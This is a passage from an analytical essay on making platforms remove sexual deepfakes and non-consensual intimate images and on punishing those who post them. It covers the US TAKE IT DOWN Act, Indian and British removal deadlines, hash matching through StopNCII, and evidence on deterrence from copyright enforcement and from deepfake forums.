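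Opponents reply that a platform facing liability will delete too much. The deterrence inequality shows why. Suppose keeping a post is worth $1 to a platform, and the platform would owe $10,000 if the post proved unlawful. Even if the platform is 99 per cent sure the post is lawful, its expected liability is $100, so it deletes the post. It would keep the post only if the chance of its being unlawful were below one in 10,000. *Why There Is No Due Process Online* (2019) traces the problem to regulators pushing companies harder to remove bad material than to avoid removing good material. On this view, a penalty for wrongful removal would be better than immunity.

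Companies may also withdraw useful services. In the United States, a statute called Section 230 shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. The Cato Institute's *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230* predicts that with weaker protection, platforms would remove lawful speech, limit features or leave some markets, and that large incumbents would gain. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, reject the economic case for such a broad shield. They argue that platforms can profit from letting bad actors stay, and that automated monitoring has made it feasible to prevent many harms.

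The harm from over-removal depends on what a platform deletes by mistake. If it hides a few consensual nudes along with the deepfakes, the public loses little, though the people who posted them may lose income. But deleting every post that accuses someone of a crime would also remove true accusations. The case for making platforms liable is therefore stronger for sexual deepfakes than for defamation.

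### Using both at once

Suppose there are 1,000 wrongs, each doing 100 units of harm, for a total of 100,000. Suppose also that quick removal halves the harm of each wrong and that a penalty prevents a fifth of the wrongs.

| Policy | Number of wrongs | Harm per wrong | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Penalty only | 800 | 100 | 80,000 |
| Quick removal only | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |
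| Both | 800 | 50 | 40,000 |

Combining the penalty with quick removal prevents the most harm, but each adds less when the other is already in place. The penalty prevents 20,000 units of harm by itself but only 10,000 when removal is quick, because quick removal halves the harm each wrong does.

Quick removal can hinder punishment by destroying evidence. The table leaves out any such interference between the two policies. If a platform erases an anonymous poster's account and upload records as soon as a victim complains, the police may have nothing to trace. If this cut the share of offenders they identify from one in two to one in ten, the chance of punishment in the earlier calculation would drop from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

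Even if the penalty then deterred nobody, total harm would be 50,000, well below the 80,000 with the penalty alone. On these figures, leaving images up to help the police would cause more harm than it prevents. It should also be unnecessary if the platform suspends the image, hiding it at once but keeping a copy and the upload records for a limited time. However, the victim has to accept that a company still holds a picture she wants destroyed, and a small site may keep no useful records.

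Quick removal can also shrink the damages that a victim can prove. Suppose an image would do $10,000 of provable harm if it stayed up, but $3,000 if the platform removed it within an hour. If the poster has a 5 per cent chance of having to pay, his expected cost falls from $500 to $150. A man who values posting at $200 would then go ahead, unless quick removal also made posting worth less to him. A fixed sanction avoids this problem. Examples are copyright's statutory damages and a criminal penalty for posting that does not depend on how many people saw the image.

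But a fixed sanction can slow removal. Once the man has posted, he faces the same penalty whether he deletes the image that evening or leaves it up for a year. He may prefer to leave it, since deleting it would show that he controls the account. Under the British officer's threat, by contrast, the man could avoid the search by taking the pictures down. A law could give offenders a similar reason to act by setting one penalty for posting and adding to it for each day they leave the image up.

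## How quickly reported images come down, and whether they stay down

A penalty that grew by the day would give posters a reason to delete an image. Platforms already have a reason, because the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires them to remove reported images within 48 hours. The Act's criminal provisions took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Platforms had another year to prepare for removal requests, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced the removal requirement since 19 May 2026.

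### What a platform has to do

The removal duty applies to websites, online services and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' material. The FTC gives social media, messaging, image sharing and gaming as examples. The duty also applies to any business that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images, such as "revenge porn" sites. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, it excludes email and broadband providers, as well as sites that mainly show material they choose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comments section.

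Anyone identifiable in an image can ask a platform to remove it. A recognisable face or a distinctive birthmark is enough. Someone authorised to act for the person can also make the request, and for a child that may be a parent or guardian, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The person in the image does not need an account on the platform.

A valid request is in writing and contains:

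1. the signature, on paper or electronic, of the person in the image or their representative;
2. enough information for the platform to identify and find the image;
3. a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to judge this;
4. contact details.

This closes the first of the two gaps in section 512, because the request depends on who is in the picture rather than who owns it. The procedure is close to what one of the victims Qiwei and colleagues interviewed wanted, though the Act gives the poster no formal way to reply. The Act covers both fake and real images, but only if they are intimate. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that bikini and lingerie pictures fall outside the definition, so a victim of the bikini deepfakes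 Grok produced in early 2026 would have to rely on a platform's own rules.

A platform has 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The 48 hours do not start if the request has no signature or is too vague for the platform to find the image.

How far this closes the second gap, copies the victim has not reported, depends on what "identical" means. If it means the same file, a platform could leave up a copy saved at a smaller size. If it means the same picture, the platform needs software that recognises a picture after its file has changed. The FTC tells platforms that victims do not have to report duplicates and that platforms must find them within the same 48 hours. But Orrick considers it unclear what counts as a reasonable effort. Pfefferkorn questions whether the duty to look for duplicates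 is constitutional, and notes that Congress deliberately did not require platforms to search for child sexual abuse images.

The Act does not explicitly require platforms to keep an image down after removing it. If someone uploads the image again, the victim may have to send another request. The FTC advises platforms to "consider" technology that would block the new upload, but does not say they must use it.

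A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Suppose that checking and removing a reported image costs $20 in staff time. By the deterrence formula, the maximum penalty outweighs that cost if the platform sees more than about a 1 in 2,650 chance of having to pay. A company with American offices probably sees a higher chance than that, but the anonymous operator of a site abroad may not. The Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that misses the deadline, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it.

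### The first six months

A removal deadline does little for victims who can't find the reporting form. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026 to see how victims could report sexual deepfakes. By the legal deadline, it had found a way to report them at every service except Apple, whose App Store let users report an app for pornography but had no specific option for deepfakes.

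Reporting routes varied a lot between services. At five of the 16, including Bluesky and Twitch, Indicator found no reporting link for people who were not logged in, although two said they would provide one from 19 May. On Snapchat, where the Aledo pictures had stayed up for months, none of the three in-app reporting routes Indicator tried had an option for deepfakes. A review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the platforms' free forms down the search results.

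Indicator examined the forms but did not measure how quickly platforms removed images. Having a form is weak evidence that a platform handles reports well. In 2024, for example, researchers used X's reporting system to flag deepfake nudes, and X failed to remove them. Meta told Indicator that it had been complying with the new Act for several months before the deadline.

The FTC has mostly issued warnings so far. In the week before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make one. The next day it sent warning letters to a dozen companies that it did not name. According to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, some of them let users alter a picture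 to make a person appear nude. The FTC (2026) gave recipients 48 hours to contact it about how they would comply, and said the letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Act. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still explaining to victims how to complain about a missed deadline. The closest case came in October, when the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. The FTC accused the company of misleading customers into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, not of failing to remove images as a platform. Federal prosecutors have moved faster against individuals, with at least one conviction and two further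 arrests by June.

The FTC may have brought no case because six months is a short time for an investigation, because the large platforms are complying, or because it is not looking hard for violations. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that she expected uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how long they take to act on them. Pfefferkorn wants platforms to add these figures to the removal reports that many already publish. She suspects a platform would publish its average time only if it was under 48 hours. Until someone publishes such figures or runs a test with real requests, outsiders will know the 48-hour legal limit but not how quickly images actually come down.

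### Shorter and broader deadlines elsewhere

India has set a much shorter limit. Since 20 February 2026, platforms there have had two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about nudity, non-consensual intimate images, impersonation or altered pictures, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*. For other complaints about material concerning an individual, the limit is 36 hours, down from 72, as Bar and Bench report in *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content*. When a court or the government orders a platform to remove unlawful material, the platform has three hours, down from 36. Press coverage, including Hairsine's (2026) *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, concentrated on the three-hour limit. The two-hour limit matters more to the victim of a sexual deepfake because it applies without an order from a court or the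 government.

The half-lives from Schneider and Rizoiu give an idea of how much the shorter limit helps. The example is again a victim who discovers an image on Instagram after a day and reports it at once, and a platform that uses all the time the law allows.

| Rule | Time allowed after the report | Age of the post at removal | Share of views still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| India since February 2026 | 2 hours | 26 hours | 41% |
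| India before that | 24 hours | 48 hours | 19% |
| United States | 48 hours | 72 hours | 8% |

On this estimate, the two-hour rule prevents about five times as many views as the American rule. On Facebook, all three rules would come too late, because nearly all views happen in the day before the victim finds the image. A short legal limit helps most when victims find the image early, but it leaves moderators very little time to check whether a complaint is genuine.

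Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, sets a 48-hour limit for removing reported images. The Act covers search engines as well as platforms, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains. A search engine has to stop showing the reported image in its results, which Hanson (2026) calls "de-indexing" in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*. The American definition of a covered platform does not mention search engines, although Google offers a form for requesting removal from its results.

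The British duty is also clearer about copies. According to the UK government, it covers the reported image and anything "the same, or substantially the same", so it would cover a resized copy even though the file is different. But the duty is to run proportionate systems designed to remove reported images in time, so a British platform would more likely have to answer for a pattern of failures than for a single mishandled request, which may be enough to break the American law.

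Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the duty. If it finds a breach, it can issue a formal decision ordering a company to remove intimate images, and disobeying that order is a crime. As with the police officer's phone call to the former boyfriend, the recipient can avoid punishment by taking the image down. But the rule is not fully in operation. In September 2026 Ofcom said it would consult by the end of the year on how to change its codes of practice to reflect the 48-hour limit.

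Congress may extend removal requests beyond intimate images. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would let people report AI-generated deepfakes for removal, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Judging by the description, this may be the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI replicas of their voice and likeness. A few senators worried about free speech but thought they could resolve the problem before the full Senate voted.

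### How hash sharing works

These deadlines apply once an image is online and somebody has found it. Hash sharing can catch later copies. The best-known service for adults is StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL has run since 2021. "NCII" stands for non-consensual intimate images.

According to *How StopNCII.org Works*, the victim selects a picture or video on their phone or computer, and software on the device computes its hash. Only the hash leaves the device. The victim gets a case number and a PIN to check on progress. StopNCII passes the hash to participating companies, which compare it with the hashes of material on their services. If a company finds a match that breaks its own policy on intimate image abuse, it removes the image.

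That last condition exists because nobody at StopNCII sees the picture, so a match shows only that someone has submitted it. The platform still has to decide whether it is an abusive image, a consensual one, or a holiday photograph submitted by mistake or out of spite. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, keeps a similar list for child sexual abuse images, and its *All-time hash data* gives a total of 3,224,085 hashes. IWF staff, however, assess each image before adding its hash to the list.

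The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity, runs a service, also called Take It Down, for people who were under 18 in the picture. It works in much the same way, and adults can use it for pictures taken when they were children. Users do not give their names, so NCMEC cannot tell them whether a platform has found their picture.

Unlike notices, both services can help before an image is posted, which matters a great deal to someone facing blackmail. A woman who knows that her former partner has a real photograph of her can submit its hash, and participating platforms can then block the first upload.

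With a deepfake this is much harder, because someone else makes the picture on their own device and the victim usually learns of it after it is online. StopNCII accepts AI-generated images, but the victim must have a copy. NCMEC tells children not to download a sexual image to submit it, and to use the device the picture was originally taken on. The Aledo girls had no such device. NCMEC directs people in that position to its CyberTipline, where they can report the image and get help removing it.

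Platforms can fill some of this gap by sharing hashes of the images they remove. A platform that receives a girl's report of a deepfake already holds the file, so it can compute the hash itself. The FTC recommends that platforms send these hashes to NCMEC or StopNCII. In November 2025, Meta said in a statement published by SWGfL that it would soon start using StopNCII to share hashes of images it had removed. One successful report could then protect the victim on every participating platform, which the Act alone does not do.

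### Exact and perceptual hashes

Whether a hash can be used to find a copy of an image depends on how the software computes the hash. Identical files always have the same exact hash, but any change to a file produces a completely different one. Apps often resize or compress pictures on upload, so a copy can look the same to a person but have a different exact hash.

A perceptual hash describes how the picture looks. PDQ, which Facebook released for general use in 2019, is a common one. It shrinks the picture, removes the colour and measures 256 features of the pattern of light and dark. It records each feature as 1 if its value is above the median and 0 otherwise, which produces a string of 256 bits. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their strings differ. A usual setting treats 31 or fewer differences as a match.

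A shortened example with 16 bits shows the comparison:

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Same picture at a smaller size | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 0110 1010 0111 1001 | 8 |

A limit of 31 bits in 256 is about 12 per cent, which allows only one differing bit in 16, so the smaller copy is a match and the unrelated picture is not. SHA-256, a widely used exact hash, also has 256 bits, but the smaller copy's hash would differ from the original's in about 128 of them, as an unrelated file's would.

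False matches should be rare. If each bit were random, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128 of the 256 bits, and almost always in between 100 and 156, far above the limit of 31. But many real pictures have similar layouts, so their bits are less random and false matches are more likely than this calculation suggests. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also produce more false matches.

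A platform that used only exact hashes might claim to have looked for "identical" copies, the American law's term, but it would miss many that a victim would call identical. It would have trouble showing that it had looked for copies that are "substantially the same", the British law's term. Orrick advises companies to consider whether their tools are good enough, and mentions perceptual hashing because it can detect altered copies.

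### How many images the lists protect

By November 2025 StopNCII was protecting 2 million images, 97 per cent more than in 2024, and had supported more than 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). Bluesky had just joined StopNCII, and in May 2026 the consumer technology site Techlicious listed Meta, Pornhub, Reddit, TikTok and X among the participants.

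These numbers are small compared with the problem, though large for a service that was four years old. Over those four years, 785,000 cases averages fewer than 200,000 a year worldwide. SWGfL's own research suggests that more than 369,000 women experience intimate image abuse each year in the UK. Even if every case had come from a different woman in the UK, StopNCII would have reached only about half of those affected there.

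The figures also count what people have submitted, not how many uploads the platforms blocked or how many images they removed, so they do not measure how well the system works. The platforms might have blocked a hundred uploads of a listed image, or nobody might ever have tried to post it.

Even less is public about NCMEC's service. Techlicious names Facebook, Instagram, Pornhub, YouPorn, OnlyFans and Yubo as participants. NCMEC's *2023 Reports by ESP* (2024), a table of the reports it received from online services, lists 48,253 for "Take It Down", compared with 713,055 for Snapchat. It is unclear whether the "Take It Down" figure counts submissions by young people or something else, and the figure is now three years old.

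### Ofcom's hash-matching rules

Participation in these lists is voluntary in the United States but has become hard to avoid in Britain. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), published on 18 May, recommends that certain services use hash matching, with a list at least as good as StopNCII's. The measure took effect on 30 September.

The measure applies to services with a medium or high risk of intimate image abuse, and the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* says that these can include small services if the risk is high enough. It covers images uploaded to platforms and known images that keep appearing in search results. When the software finds a match, the company has to judge whether the image is illegal.

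Ofcom (2026) warned on 9 September that a company that refuses to use hash matching must prove that it curbs the spread of these images by other equally effective means. Fines can reach 10 per cent of global annual revenue, or $1 billion for a platform with revenue of $10 billion. The FTC would need to prove nearly 19,000 violations to reach the same sum.

Ofcom has also moved faster than the FTC. It opened an enforcement programme three weeks before the measure took effect, concentrating on adult sites and instant messaging, where it considers the risk particularly high. By 26 October it had contacted 25 services and opened investigations into two unnamed adult sites (Ofcom, *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). Several of the 25 were already installing StopNCII's system.

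StopNCII had been available since 2021, but some high-risk services adopted it only when the regulator wrote to them. The threat of a fine seems to have persuaded them after an invitation had not. This is evidence that a remedy-first measure can depend on the threat of punishment, although some of these services may have planned to join anyway.

Several other services responded by blocking visitors from the UK. This helps British victims somewhat, because people near them can no longer open the site without getting around the block. But people outside the UK can still see the images, and victims in other countries gain nothing.

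The Crime and Policing Act could take matching further by providing for an official register of intimate images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* mentions the Revenge Porn Helpline, which SWGfL also runs, as a possible host. The register could support a true staydown duty because, according to Osborne Clarke, the government can require companies to take down registered images and prevent users from encountering them, with penalties of up to £3 million.

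### Images that no list will catch

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined how sites that host deepfake pornography treat removal requests. One site appears to ignore both copyright notices and requests under the Take It Down Act, and offers no formal way to ask for removal. Another generally seems to comply, at least after the fact, and keeps a growing list of people and publishers who have asked it not to host their material. A request can therefore be worth sending even to these sites. If it fails, the victim can still ask search engines to remove the link.

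On a service with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can see a picture, so the company cannot compare it with a list in the usual way. NCMEC tells users that its hashes will not work on encrypted services. Notices do not work much better there. Indicator points out that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages that victims cannot see. Victims can hardly tell the platform where those messages are. Much of the sharing within a school may happen in such groups.

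The third limit, and the most important for AI, is that a new deepfake of the same woman matches no hash on the list. Perceptual hashing does not solve this, because it matches slightly altered copies of a listed picture, not new pictures of the same person.

A simple calculation shows how much difference quick removal can still make. If someone keeps posting new images at a steady rate, then on average

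images online at any time = new images per day × days each one stays up

Suppose a man posts a new deepfake of a woman every day, she finds each one after a day, and the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it. Each image stays up for three days, so three are online at any time. India's two-hour limit would reduce this to just over one on average. Even if the platform removed each image as soon as she reported it, one would still be online at any time, and she would have to send a new report every day for as long as he continued.

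## Whether punishment reduces copying and image abuse

Removing deepfakes, however quickly, doesn't stop a man from posting a new one every day. Fear of punishment might stop him, but there is little research on whether it does. Deterrence has a much longer record in copyright, because the music and film industries have spent more than 20 years trying to frighten people out of copying their work.

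### Suing people who shared music

On 8 September 2003, American record companies sued 261 people for sharing songs over networks such as Kazaa, whose users copy files directly from one another's computers. The companies' investigators used the same software to find people offering the companies' songs and recorded their internet addresses. Most of the people the companies went after settled for between $3,000 and $11,000, according to *RIAA v. The People*, a critical history by EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the campaign.

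The music industry's lawsuits were meant to frighten other file sharers, and at first they seem to have worked. *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006) tracked 2,056 Kazaa users, chosen from a pool of the 6,000 most active, without contacting them. The tracking ran for a year from March 2003, three months before the industry announced that it would sue. According to passages quoted in Freezenet's *What Filesharing Studies Really Say*, most of the heavy sharers cut the number of files they offered, typically by more than 90 per cent, and most of the lighter sharers cut theirs to about a third of the original level.

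In December 2003, in the middle of the study, a federal appeals court held that the record companies could not use the DMCA's subpoena power to identify file sharers, because the songs were on the users' own computers and not on the internet provider's. The ruling provides a rough check on the deterrence model, which predicts more sharing when the chance of being caught falls. After the ruling, the number of files shared began to rise again.

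Surveys also found a large drop in music downloading. In spring 2003, 29 per cent of American internet users, or about 35 million people, said they downloaded music. By the winter, the figure had fallen to 14 per cent, or about 18 million, according to Mark (2004) in *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads*. Pew Research Center's *Sharp decline in music file swappers* reported that a fifth of those who still downloaded or shared files said they did so less often because of the lawsuits. Some people may have kept downloading but stopped admitting it to telephone interviewers.

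The first 261 lawsuits amounted to one for every 134,000 downloaders, so the risk of being sued was tiny. If the surveys are roughly right, people were reacting to the news coverage rather than to that risk.

The fear doesn't seem to have lasted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stopped collecting data about five weeks after the last legal event they studied, and could not rule out that some Kazaa users had moved to other networks. Plenty of music was still available on Kazaa. By 2008 the record companies had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, but EFF reports that downloading was more popular than ever. EFF puts the number of American file sharers in the tens of millions. If there were 20 million, each had about a 1 in 670 chance of being targeted over five years, which at the usual settlements is an expected cost of $4.50 to $16.50.

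Harsher penalties for a few people did not reduce copying much. In the first case to reach trial, the court held Jammie Thomas liable for $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. The judge later granted her a new trial and urged Congress to lower the penalties for people who don't profit from copying. The record companies also wrongly accused Sarah Ward, who had a Macintosh, of downloading rap music with Kazaa, which ran only on Windows.

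### Warnings in France

France tried warning a very large number of people instead. Under a 2009 law known as HADOPI, after the agency that ran it, someone whose internet account was used for illegal file sharing got a warning the first two times. After a third time within a year, the agency could refer the case to a criminal court, which could suspend the person's internet access for up to a month.

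Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, looked for an effect in the four major record labels' weekly iTunes sales from July 2008 to May 2011. They compared France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, where sales had followed a similar path until then. The method, known as difference-in-differences, is a subtraction:

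effect = change in France − average change in the other countries

On a logarithmic scale, song sales rose by 0.431 in France and 0.228 elsewhere. The difference of 0.203 means French sales were about 22.5 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Other versions of the calculation gave increases of up to 25 per cent. The increase was 30 per cent for rap and hip hop, which people pirated most, and 7 per cent for a group of little-pirated genres that included classical and jazz. This pattern is consistent with a fall in piracy, although the difference between genres was not statistically significant.

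Sales pulled ahead in spring 2009, when the debate in parliament was making headlines. The law did not take effect until that October, the first warnings went out in September 2010, and France had not penalised anyone by the time the data ended. The increase lasted for those two years and may have faded slightly, but the change was too small to be sure of. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the law brought in €13.8 million a year in iTunes revenue, against reported running costs of about €12 million, though they counted only one shop and one kind of product. The record industry's international federation paid Danaher to present the results and to write a non-technical version.

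*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) reached a different conclusion from a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. On average, respondents put the chance that the agency would catch an illegal downloader at 36 per cent, which was far too high. In a simple comparison, people who thought the chance was ten percentage points higher were only one percentage point less likely to use the monitored networks.

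Even that small link might run the other way, because people who pirate and get away with it learn that the risk is low. To correct for this, Arnold and colleagues used many respondents' mistaken belief that the agency also monitored copying between hard drives and USB sticks. This belief raised their estimate of the risk but should not otherwise have affected their use of file-sharing networks. After the correction, the perceived chance of being caught had no significant effect on whether people pirated or how often. People with many friends who pirated also tended to switch to download sites that the agency did not monitor.

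Arnold and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect part of this. In their model, a first warning carries no penalty, so someone who wants free music always gains by starting to pirate, however likely the warning is. The prospect of using up a warning should reduce how much people pirate, but not stop them from starting. A law that warns first therefore allows everyone one offence without punishment, which matters much more when the offence is making a fake nude of a classmate than when it is pirating a song.

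The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Arnold and colleagues attribute the rise in sales to public education, but Danaher and colleagues note that the agency did no public education until mid-2010, more than a year after the rise began. The survey also compared French people with one another, so it could not detect a fear that had affected all of them equally, and it took place three years after the headlines. By December 2013 the agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, but only 54 cases had led to legal action, or about one for every 44,000 people warned. The French may well have been frightened in 2009 and realized by 2012 that little would happen to them.

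### Closing the sites

Governments have also acted against the sites that make copying easy. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting service that carried about 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic, and police arrested its founder in New Zealand.

In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) tested whether closing Megaupload increased legal film sales by checking whether sales rose most in countries where the site had been most popular. In the month before the closure, nearly 17 per cent of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with under 2 per cent in the United States. They found the expected pattern across 12 countries, and estimated that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent over the next 18 weeks.

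Cinemas did not benefit in the same way. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, compared films that had been available on Megaupload with films that had not, in 14 countries. Megaupload's closure reduced box office revenue on average, and only films on wide release gained. They suggest that people who watched pirated copies had been recommending smaller films to people who then paid to see them.

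Unlike the previous two studies, *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) measured piracy itself, after the unexpected closure of kino.to, a large German site for streaming unlicensed films. It compared the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three other countries. Piracy fell significantly, but users quickly found other unlicensed sites and few turned to legal ones. In an earlier summary, Aguiar and colleagues add that the sites that took over were smaller and more numerous, which could make the next closure less effective.

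After the Megaupload case, several file hosts closed or limited their services because they feared they would be prosecuted next. One of them, Fileserve, limited users to downloading files they had uploaded themselves, which made it useless for piracy. A company with servers and a bank account has more reason to fear prosecution than an anonymous user does.

Copyright infringement differs from image abuse in ways that make the comparison uncertain. Someone who gives up piracy can pay for music or films, and *The Decline of Online Piracy* (Quintais and Poort, 2019) attributes the fall in infringement to markets rather than enforcement. Nobody sells a lawful version of a fake nude of a colleague, so a person who wants one either breaks the law or goes without. The standard of success also differs. A film studio gains if 7 per cent of its pirates start paying, but a woman gains very little when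 her picture moves from one site to another.

### Deepfake forums after the Take It Down Act

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, is the most direct test of whether punishment reduces sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which would make publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime. President Trump had indicated he would sign it, so it was all but certain to become law. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, closed, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether people posted less on three other sites afterwards. One was the anonymous message board 4chan, and they withhold the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors.

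The researchers used a method called a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. Each site also has categories for ordinary pornography, which the new law should hardly affect. The researchers looked for a weighted blend of these categories that had closely followed the deepfake category before April. Suppose 70 per cent of the posts in one category plus 30 per cent of those in another had matched it at about 1,000 posts a week. If the blend later rises to 1,100 and the deepfake category to 1,800, the estimated effect is 700 extra posts a week.

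A gap like this can arise by chance. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other categories as if the law had targeted it, and compared how far each one then diverged from its own blend. If the deepfake category diverged the most out of 27, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent.

The results cover the 23 weeks after the House vote:

| Site and category | Average posts a week, whole study | Posts a week above or below expected | Rank |
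|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | about 1,500 | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | about 900 | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | about 200 | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | about 480 | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | about 10,000 | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Posting rose well above the expected level in three of the five categories, and the difference in the other two was not statistically significant. Website A also gained 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, and the AI-generated category on Website B gained 11 more. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

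These figures rule out a large fall in posting on the three sites, but they are weaker evidence that the law caused a rise. The law and the closure of MrDeepfakes came a week apart, and the closure would have sent users elsewhere even if the law had frightened some of them into stopping. But those users probably don't account for the whole increase. Earlier researchers counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, an average of about 134 a week over its seven years. The increase on Website A alone was more than five times that, although MrDeepfakes may have been much busier near the end.

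The timing on two of the sites also makes it harder to attribute the rise in posts to the law. On Website A, posting began to rise above the blend in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the starting date back to that deadline, the estimate barely changed, at 763 extra posts a week. Users may have anticipated the American law, or something else may have started the rise. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, so its users came back with nearly two weeks of unmet requests just as the House voted. With only ten boards to compare, its first place would also occur by chance one time in ten.

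A more basic problem is that AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout 2025. That would not have made ordinary pornography grow, so a blend of ordinary categories could not account for it. On Website B, the AI-generated category grew faster than expected while the older "fakes" category kept growing at about the expected rate, which fits this explanation. Users there choose their own labels, so some may have changed how they tagged the same kind of picture. An AI-generated picture also does not necessarily show a real person.

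The data end in September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to remove reported images and a year before a court sentenced anyone under the Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore tested the combined effect of news of a law and the loss of one site. In France, news of a law was enough to raise music sales, but here it doesn't seem to have deterred people.

Conversations on 4chan suggest why. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan thread where people make sexual deepfakes and teach others to make them. Users knew about the Act but often dismissed it. In October 2025 one asked whether anyone had been arrested for their posts, and another replied that no one had. Users also understood that the Act covers people who publish images but not those who request them, advertise the tools or teach newcomers. One reassured British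 users that fake celebrity pornography was still legal in Britain.

### Cases against individuals and sites

The man on 4chan was wrong about arrests. Four months earlier, Ohio police had handed James Strahler's case to the FBI, which led to his arrest on federal charges.

Strahler's 15-year sentence in September 2026 is the heaviest penalty so far in a case under the Act, but it is weak evidence of what the Act does by itself, because he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse as well as to publishing deepfakes. Someone who posts one fake nude of a colleague has no reason to expect a sentence close to that. One woman and her mother received 31 calls and texts from Strahler in nine days, including threats of sexual assault, and he made images of boys from his community in sex acts with their mothers and grandmothers.

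Being charged twice did not deter Strahler before his federal arrest. According to 404 Media, local police charged him with several misdemeanours in January 2025 and released him, and he went on harassing his victims. They brought more misdemeanour charges in April, and he posted a $50,000 bond. In June more women came forward. Prison will stop him mainly by keeping him away from a phone, which criminologists call incapacitation. Incapacitation reduces the number of wrongs even if nobody fears punishment, but it prevents only those the prisoner would have committed, which can be a lot if he makes images by the hundred.

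In June 2026 the Justice Department seized the domain names CFake.com and SOCFake.com, the first such seizure under the Act. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, which had 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Italian police had tipped off the Americans and shared evidence with France. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, whom they accuse of helping to run the site.

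A seizure like this both punishes the operator and cuts off access to the images. It can help thousands of victims at once, including people who never knew they were on the site. But it takes only the address, so anyone with a copy of the files can post them at another one. The kino.to case suggests that many users will look for another site, and the 200,000 account holders here have seen the police arrest one administrator.

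Australia has used a civil penalty instead. Its online safety regulator sued Anthony Rotondo for posting deepfakes of prominent Australian women on MrDeepfakes, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay A$343,500. The court had already fined him A$25,000 for contempt because he disobeyed its orders. The victims did not have to pay for a lawsuit, but the case took nearly two years.

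### The chance of a sanction

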